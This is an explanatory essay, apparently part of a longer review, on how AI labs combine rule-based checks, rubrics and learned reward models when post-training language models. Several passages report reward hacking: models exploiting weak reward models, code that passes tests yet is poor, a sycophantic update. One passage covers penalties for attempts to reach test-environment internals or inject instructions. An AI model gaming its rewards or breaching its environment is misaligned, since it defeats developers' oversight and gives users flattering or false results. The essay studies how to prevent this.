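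By contrast, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares training with an overall score, a rubric score (grades on a list of criteria for the prompt) and a code check, and reports the best and steadiest results from combining all three. However, the experiment used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check, so the benefit of adding code checks is unsurprising.

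OpenAI dealt with the choice of weights by fitting them to examples. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) break the desired behaviour into simple statements, such as that the response contains an apology. A language model estimates whether each statement is true. The total reward is

R = r_p + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

where φᵢ is the grade for statement i. The team took responses whose order of quality it already knew and chose the weights that minimize the average of

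max( 0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better) )

over pairs of them. This loss reaches zero for a pair when the better response leads by at least one point, with the reward model's score included. The fitting therefore looks for weights that outweigh the reward model wherever it prefers the worse response. Like other fixed weights, these may become too small once training pushes r_p beyond its range in the examples. On a measure that combines safety with avoiding needless refusals, the method scored 97.1 and a baseline trained on human feedback scored 91.7. A language model supplies the grades, so neither part of the sum is a verified reward in the strict sense.

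### A different reward for each kind of prompt

DeepSeek says it avoids using reward models for reasoning problems because language models learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models takes computing power and complicates the process. It takes a similar approach with its newer model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases are enough for tasks that are easy to verify, and a generative reward model, which reasons about a response before scoring it, uses rubrics to judge the rest.

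DeepSeek no longer trains a conventional reward model that outputs a single number. The model being trained also scores responses, and reinforcement learning improves both its scoring and its writing. DeepSeek reports that this scoring is robust and needs few human annotations. Because the same network does both, it may fail to penalize mistakes it tends to make, much as two reward models can both favor long answers.

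NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the same kind of routing. Each training environment sends its responses to its own verifier or reward model, and the Super model learns from all of them in one run. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the Chinese developer StepFun sorts tasks more finely:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Logic, instruction following, code | Rule-based checkers |
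| Science and mathematics | A model that verifies the answer |
| Tasks with no checkable answer | A generative reward model that compares the response with a fixed reference |
| Research reports | A language model that marks each rubric item as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied |

StepFun found that a verifying model beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps on an internal model. For tasks with no checkable answer, StepFun converts the judge's confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate against the reference. Meta's CGPO makes a similar comparison with a baseline response.

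Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 (2025) with a joint reinforcement learning stage. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a blog post about the model, describes pass/fail checks for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and a rubric reward for which the model critiques its own work.

Some systems can apply both learned and verified rewards to one response. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training models to act as agents, describes a router that sends each attempt to a rule-based check, a rubric or a combination, with both scores converted to 0 or 1. Adding the two scores would let success on one make up for failure on the other, while multiplying them would not. If a rule-based check fails to run, the system has a language model judge the attempt instead. This guards against losing good answers to a broken check, and gives the policy fewer chances to exploit the language model's errors than rechecking every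 rejected answer would.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes "blending" rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models for general tasks. Its developer, Z.ai, gives the usual reason, that rules are narrow and conventional reward models are easier to game. That reason would apply equally to adding the rewards together, using one to gate another, or choosing among them by task.

Meta used an early form of switching in 2023, with two learned rewards. Touvron, Martin and colleagues, in *Llama 2*, trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, with scores R_s and R_h between 0 and 1, and combined them as

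R = R_s if the prompt is tagged as a safety risk or R_s < 0.15

R = R_h otherwise

The gate-like threshold can still rank a less safe response above a safer one. On an untagged prompt, a harmless but unhelpful answer with a safety score of R_s = 0.9 and a helpfulness score of R_h = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1. An answer with R_s = 0.14 falls below the threshold and gets 0.14, so it scores higher despite being less safe. Separate score ranges, as in Alibaba's formula for Qwen2.5-Math, would prevent this.

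### Gates and products

NVIDIA's newest formulas use gates for the extra terms that DeepSeek-R1 added to its reward. When NVIDIA trained a separate video model as part of building Nemotron 3.5 Super, it set the task reward to 0 and overrode the advantage with −5 for any response without a single, properly closed block of reasoning. Ordinary GRPO with 16 responses per prompt cannot produce an advantage below about −3.9, so a malformed response was penalized more than any wrong answer could be. NVIDIA says it did this to avoid reinforcing correct answers with malformed structure, which a sum of rewards allows.

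A length multiplier applies to the reward only when the response is correct. It is 1 for reasoning of up to 1,024 tokens, falls linearly to 0.95 at 4,096 tokens, and stays there for longer reasoning. On a multiple-choice question, a correct answer gets at least 0.95 and a wrong one gets 0, so a short wrong answer can never score higher than a long correct one.

The gate keeps right answers ranked above wrong ones, but normalization can still turn a small preference for short reasoning into a strong one during training. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct, half of them short and half longer than 4,096 tokens. The short responses get a reward of 1 and the long ones 0.95. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for eight right and eight wrong answers of equal length.

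*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes further training of the same model, including tasks in which it uses software tools. The reward is normally the share c of required criteria that the model meets, less a term for forbidden content. If the model breaks a rule about what it may change, or causes a side effect nobody asked for, the reward is instead

R = 0.25c − 0.25

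An attempt to reach the test environment's internal systems, or to inject instructions, gets −0.25 whatever else the model achieves.

The formula in effect keeps rule-breaking attempts in a low score band. An attempt that breaks a rule earns 0 if it completes the whole task and −0.125 if it completes half. If the developer had simply subtracted 0.25 for a violation, the complete but rule-breaking attempt would have earned 0.75 and beaten a clean attempt that met half the criteria. The formula is lenient in that a finished task with a harmful side effect scores the same as doing nothing.

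OpenAI uses a product to combine safety with helpfulness. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models either to comply fully or to refuse. The new reward for a response is

R = h × s

where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Detailed help with something dangerous gets close to 0 because s is close to 0. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because h is low, so the model does better to give whatever safe help it can. For example, a refusal with h = 0.2 and s = 1 gets 0.2, while a careful partial answer with h = 0.6 and s = 0.9 gets 0.54.

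Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s makes the reward for helpfulness depend on safety, but a response with h = 1 and s = 0.6 still gets 0.6, more than the careful partial answer. Both scores come from models, so the product combines two learned judgments. CGPO's gate comes closer to combining a preference score with a correctness check.

### Preference training as a late stage

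Developers can also introduce the learned reward later than the verified one. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage, because it found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose over several hundred steps while performance on competitive programming problems fell.

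The short exposure to the learned reward seems to have been enough to improve DeepSeek-R1's chat performance. The final training stage raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, from 62.1 to 87.6, and on Arena-Hard, a harder chat benchmark, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on AIME mathematics rose from 78.1 to 79.8. The Arena-Hard gain may overstate the method's benefit, because DeepSeek built the reward model's training data by having an older model compare responses using Arena-Hard's prompt format. DeepSeek also changed the mix of prompts in this stage, so the gains can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

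Limiting the number of training steps is called early stopping, and it is one of the oldest defences against overoptimization. Developers can use it without knowing the right weights for the rewards, but they need to know roughly when the preference score stops being reliable.

NVIDIA's reports show that it is still unsettled whether to train on all tasks at once or in stages. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on many environments at once, followed by a separate stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on a learned preference reward. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once is more stable and less prone to reward hacking than the company's earlier staged approach, which often made some abilities worse.

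*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) combines the two approaches. NVIDIA trained the model on 21 environments together, because training on one at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks. It used a generative reward model throughout that stage and again in a final stage of RLHF alone. Between these two stages, NVIDIA trained the model on software engineering tasks separately, because they take much longer to run and would have delayed the others.

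A later training stage can reverse gains from an earlier one. In its account of RLHF, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) mentions a performance drop so large that training could not fully recover the gains from the earlier stage, which used verified rewards.

Staging does not remove the weights either, at least in an idealized case. Suppose both stages train on the same prompt, with KL penalties β₁ and β₂, and the second stage measures its penalty from the policy that the first one produced. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then gives, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1,

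after stage 1: π₁ = π_ref exp( r_v / β₁ )

after stage 2: π₂ = π₁ exp( r_p / β₂ ) = π_ref exp( r_v / β₁ + r_p / β₂ )

The second line is also the best policy for a weighted sum with weight 1/β₁ on the verified reward, weight 1/β₂ on the learned reward and a coefficient of 1 on the KL penalty.

In the coding example, answers A, B and C scored (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). If the starting policy writes each equally often and β = 0.2 in both stages, the model writes A 95% of the time after the first stage. After the second, it writes A and B 42% of the time each and C 16% of the time. Training on an equally weighted sum with β = 0.1 would give the same result. If the second stage measured its penalty from the original policy instead, its best policy would not depend on the first stage.

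Real training stops well before this optimum, and the two stages mostly use different prompts. The calculation still shows that when the exchange rate is no longer in the reward formula, the developer sets it through the strength of the penalties and the length of each stage.

### Separate teachers, merged into one model

For several 2026 models, developers took this separation further by training a specialist for each area with whatever reward suited it, then training a single student to imitate all the specialists. DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with this method for DeepSeek-V4, using more than ten specialists. *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot AI's successor to Kimi K2, reports that the company merged nine specialists in the same way.

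The method is called on-policy distillation, because the student learns from its own responses instead of copying the teachers' responses. NVIDIA's version works as follows:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher responsible for that kind of prompt computes the probability it would have given each token.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher rates it higher than the student does, and less likely if the teacher rates it lower.

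The signal for a token is log p_teacher − log p_student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3, the signal is +0.69 when the teacher gave it 0.6 and −1.10 when the teacher gave it 0.1. This step uses no check or reward model.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives the objective as a weighted sum over areas, which amounts to minimizing

Σ λᵢ KL( π_student ‖ π_teacher i )

with each KL term measured on the prompts of area i. The weight λᵢ can be the area's share of the prompts or a multiplier on its loss. DeepSeek's formula has the same form, with weights that typically depend on each specialist's importance. NVIDIA published the prompt shares it used for Nemotron 3.5 Super, which it merged in two stages:

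| Teacher | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic tasks | 35% | none |
| Reasoning | 25% | none |
| Alignment (chat and human preferences) | 20% | 30% |
| Tool use with images | 15% | 20% |
| Reasoning about images | none | 20% |
| Video | none | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 5% | 10% |

The frozen copy is used in areas that have no teacher, to discourage the student from changing there. NVIDIA used two stages because benchmark scores improved at different speeds, and some peaked after a few steps and then declined. In the second stage, it also limited how strongly a teacher could discourage a token by setting a floor of about −0.22 on the signal.

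These shares should hardly matter in the long run if the student can treat every prompt separately, because it can then match the right teacher on each one. They matter because training is short and all the areas use the same network. The declining benchmarks suggest that the areas interfere with one another, so setting the shares still involves a trade-off between rewards.

Sending the same prompt to two teachers would bring back the weighted sum itself. Suppose one teacher is the best policy for the verified reward and the other for the learned reward, both with the same KL penalty β and the same starting policy. The student that minimizes w KL( π ‖ π_v ) + (1 − w) KL( π ‖ π_p ) over whole responses is, again apart from a constant,

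π_v^w π_p^(1−w) = π_ref exp( ( w r_v + (1 − w) r_p ) / β )

Training on the weighted sum would have produced the same policy, so the labs' method differs from a sum in assigning each prompt to a single teacher, not in the merging.

DeepSeek says it merges teachers because doing so largely avoids the performance loss common when developers mix different rewards in one run or average the weights of separate networks. NVIDIA adds that a teacher gives feedback on every token, while a verified reward usually gives one number for a whole response. But NVIDIA also found that teachers whose earlier training differed greatly from the student's did not merge well. To fix this, it added a brief warm-up in which the student imitated examples from the teachers' training data.

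Some of the teachers learn from both signals. NVIDIA trained the Ultra model's teacher for instruction following and factual accuracy on program checks, and included RLHF data to stop it overfitting to the training environments. The learned reward protects this teacher from the narrowness of the checks, although each prompt still gets only one kind of reward. NVIDIA also observed that larger and more capable models exploit weak reward models more, so it built a larger generative reward model for the chat teacher. Substantial failures had remained even with reward models that reason before scoring. If a teacher learns a bad habit from its reward, the student learns to imitate it, and the student's training includes no separate check to detect it.

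### Separate output heads

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes MAH-DPO, a method that gives each objective its own output head within one network. An output head is the final layer that turns the network's internal state into token probabilities. Each head learns from preference pairs for its own objective, and the heads share the rest of the network. A developer can use one head or combine several.

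The paper compares this method with PPO on an equally weighted sum of three normalized rewards:

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| PPO on the sum | 0.676 | 0.292 | 0.146 |
| MAH-DPO, heads combined | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 |

PPO improved helpfulness the most but scored below the starting model on the other two measures. The paper attributes the difference to keeping information about each objective separate instead of optimizing a single number.

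Another possible explanation is that PPO had not finished optimizing its own objective, the same problem as in the tests of dynamic weights. The three scores add up to 1.11 for PPO and 1.26 for MAH-DPO, even though MAH-DPO never trained on the sum. Normalization changes the effective weights, but PPO would have the higher weighted total only if helpfulness had nearly five times the weight of each of the other two. All three rewards are also learned, so this comparison does not test a sum of learned and verified rewards.

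### Whether these practices fix the faults of sums

Choosing the reward by prompt prevents a pleasant style from making up for a failed check. However, style then goes unscored on prompts with a check, and METR found that a program can pass its tests and still be one a maintainer would reject. Choosing by prompt also cannot reward a response for being both correct and liked, because it never measures both on the same response.

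On open-ended prompts, the judge's score may itself be a weighted sum. For Nemotron 3.5 Super's alignment teacher, NVIDIA scores each response by the mean of its rubric scores, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. On a four-item rubric that includes accuracy, a wrong answer that scores 0 for accuracy and 1 on the other three items would average 0.75, while a correct answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 0.6 on the others would average 0.70. A generative reward model that gives one overall score also has to trade accuracy against style, but no formula shows their relative weights.

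Some labs use gates or products, which address the problem directly. In NVIDIA's video training, good format and length cannot make up for a wrong answer, and in safe-completions, helpfulness cannot make up for an unsafe response. Of the labs' formulas described here, only CGPO and the Qwen2.5-Math formula combine a preference score with a correctness check on the same response, so few of these models could have shown the faults that theory attributes to such sums.

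The labs also justify their choices more by experience than by controlled comparisons. DeepSeek set its 400-step limit because it had observed reward hacking, and NVIDIA prefers simultaneous training because of problems with its own earlier models. Tülu 3 compares a check with and without a learned score, but does not compare a sum with a gate, or either with separate teachers.

Nearly all of these formulas come from developers that release their models' weights, so the formulas are a poor guide to how Anthropic or Google trains its models. OpenAI has published the two safety methods, but its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update gives no formula or reward weights for the full set of rewards. It is unclear from the account whether the reward based on users' ratings weakened the main reward by being added to it in a weighted sum or by replacing it on some of the training prompts.
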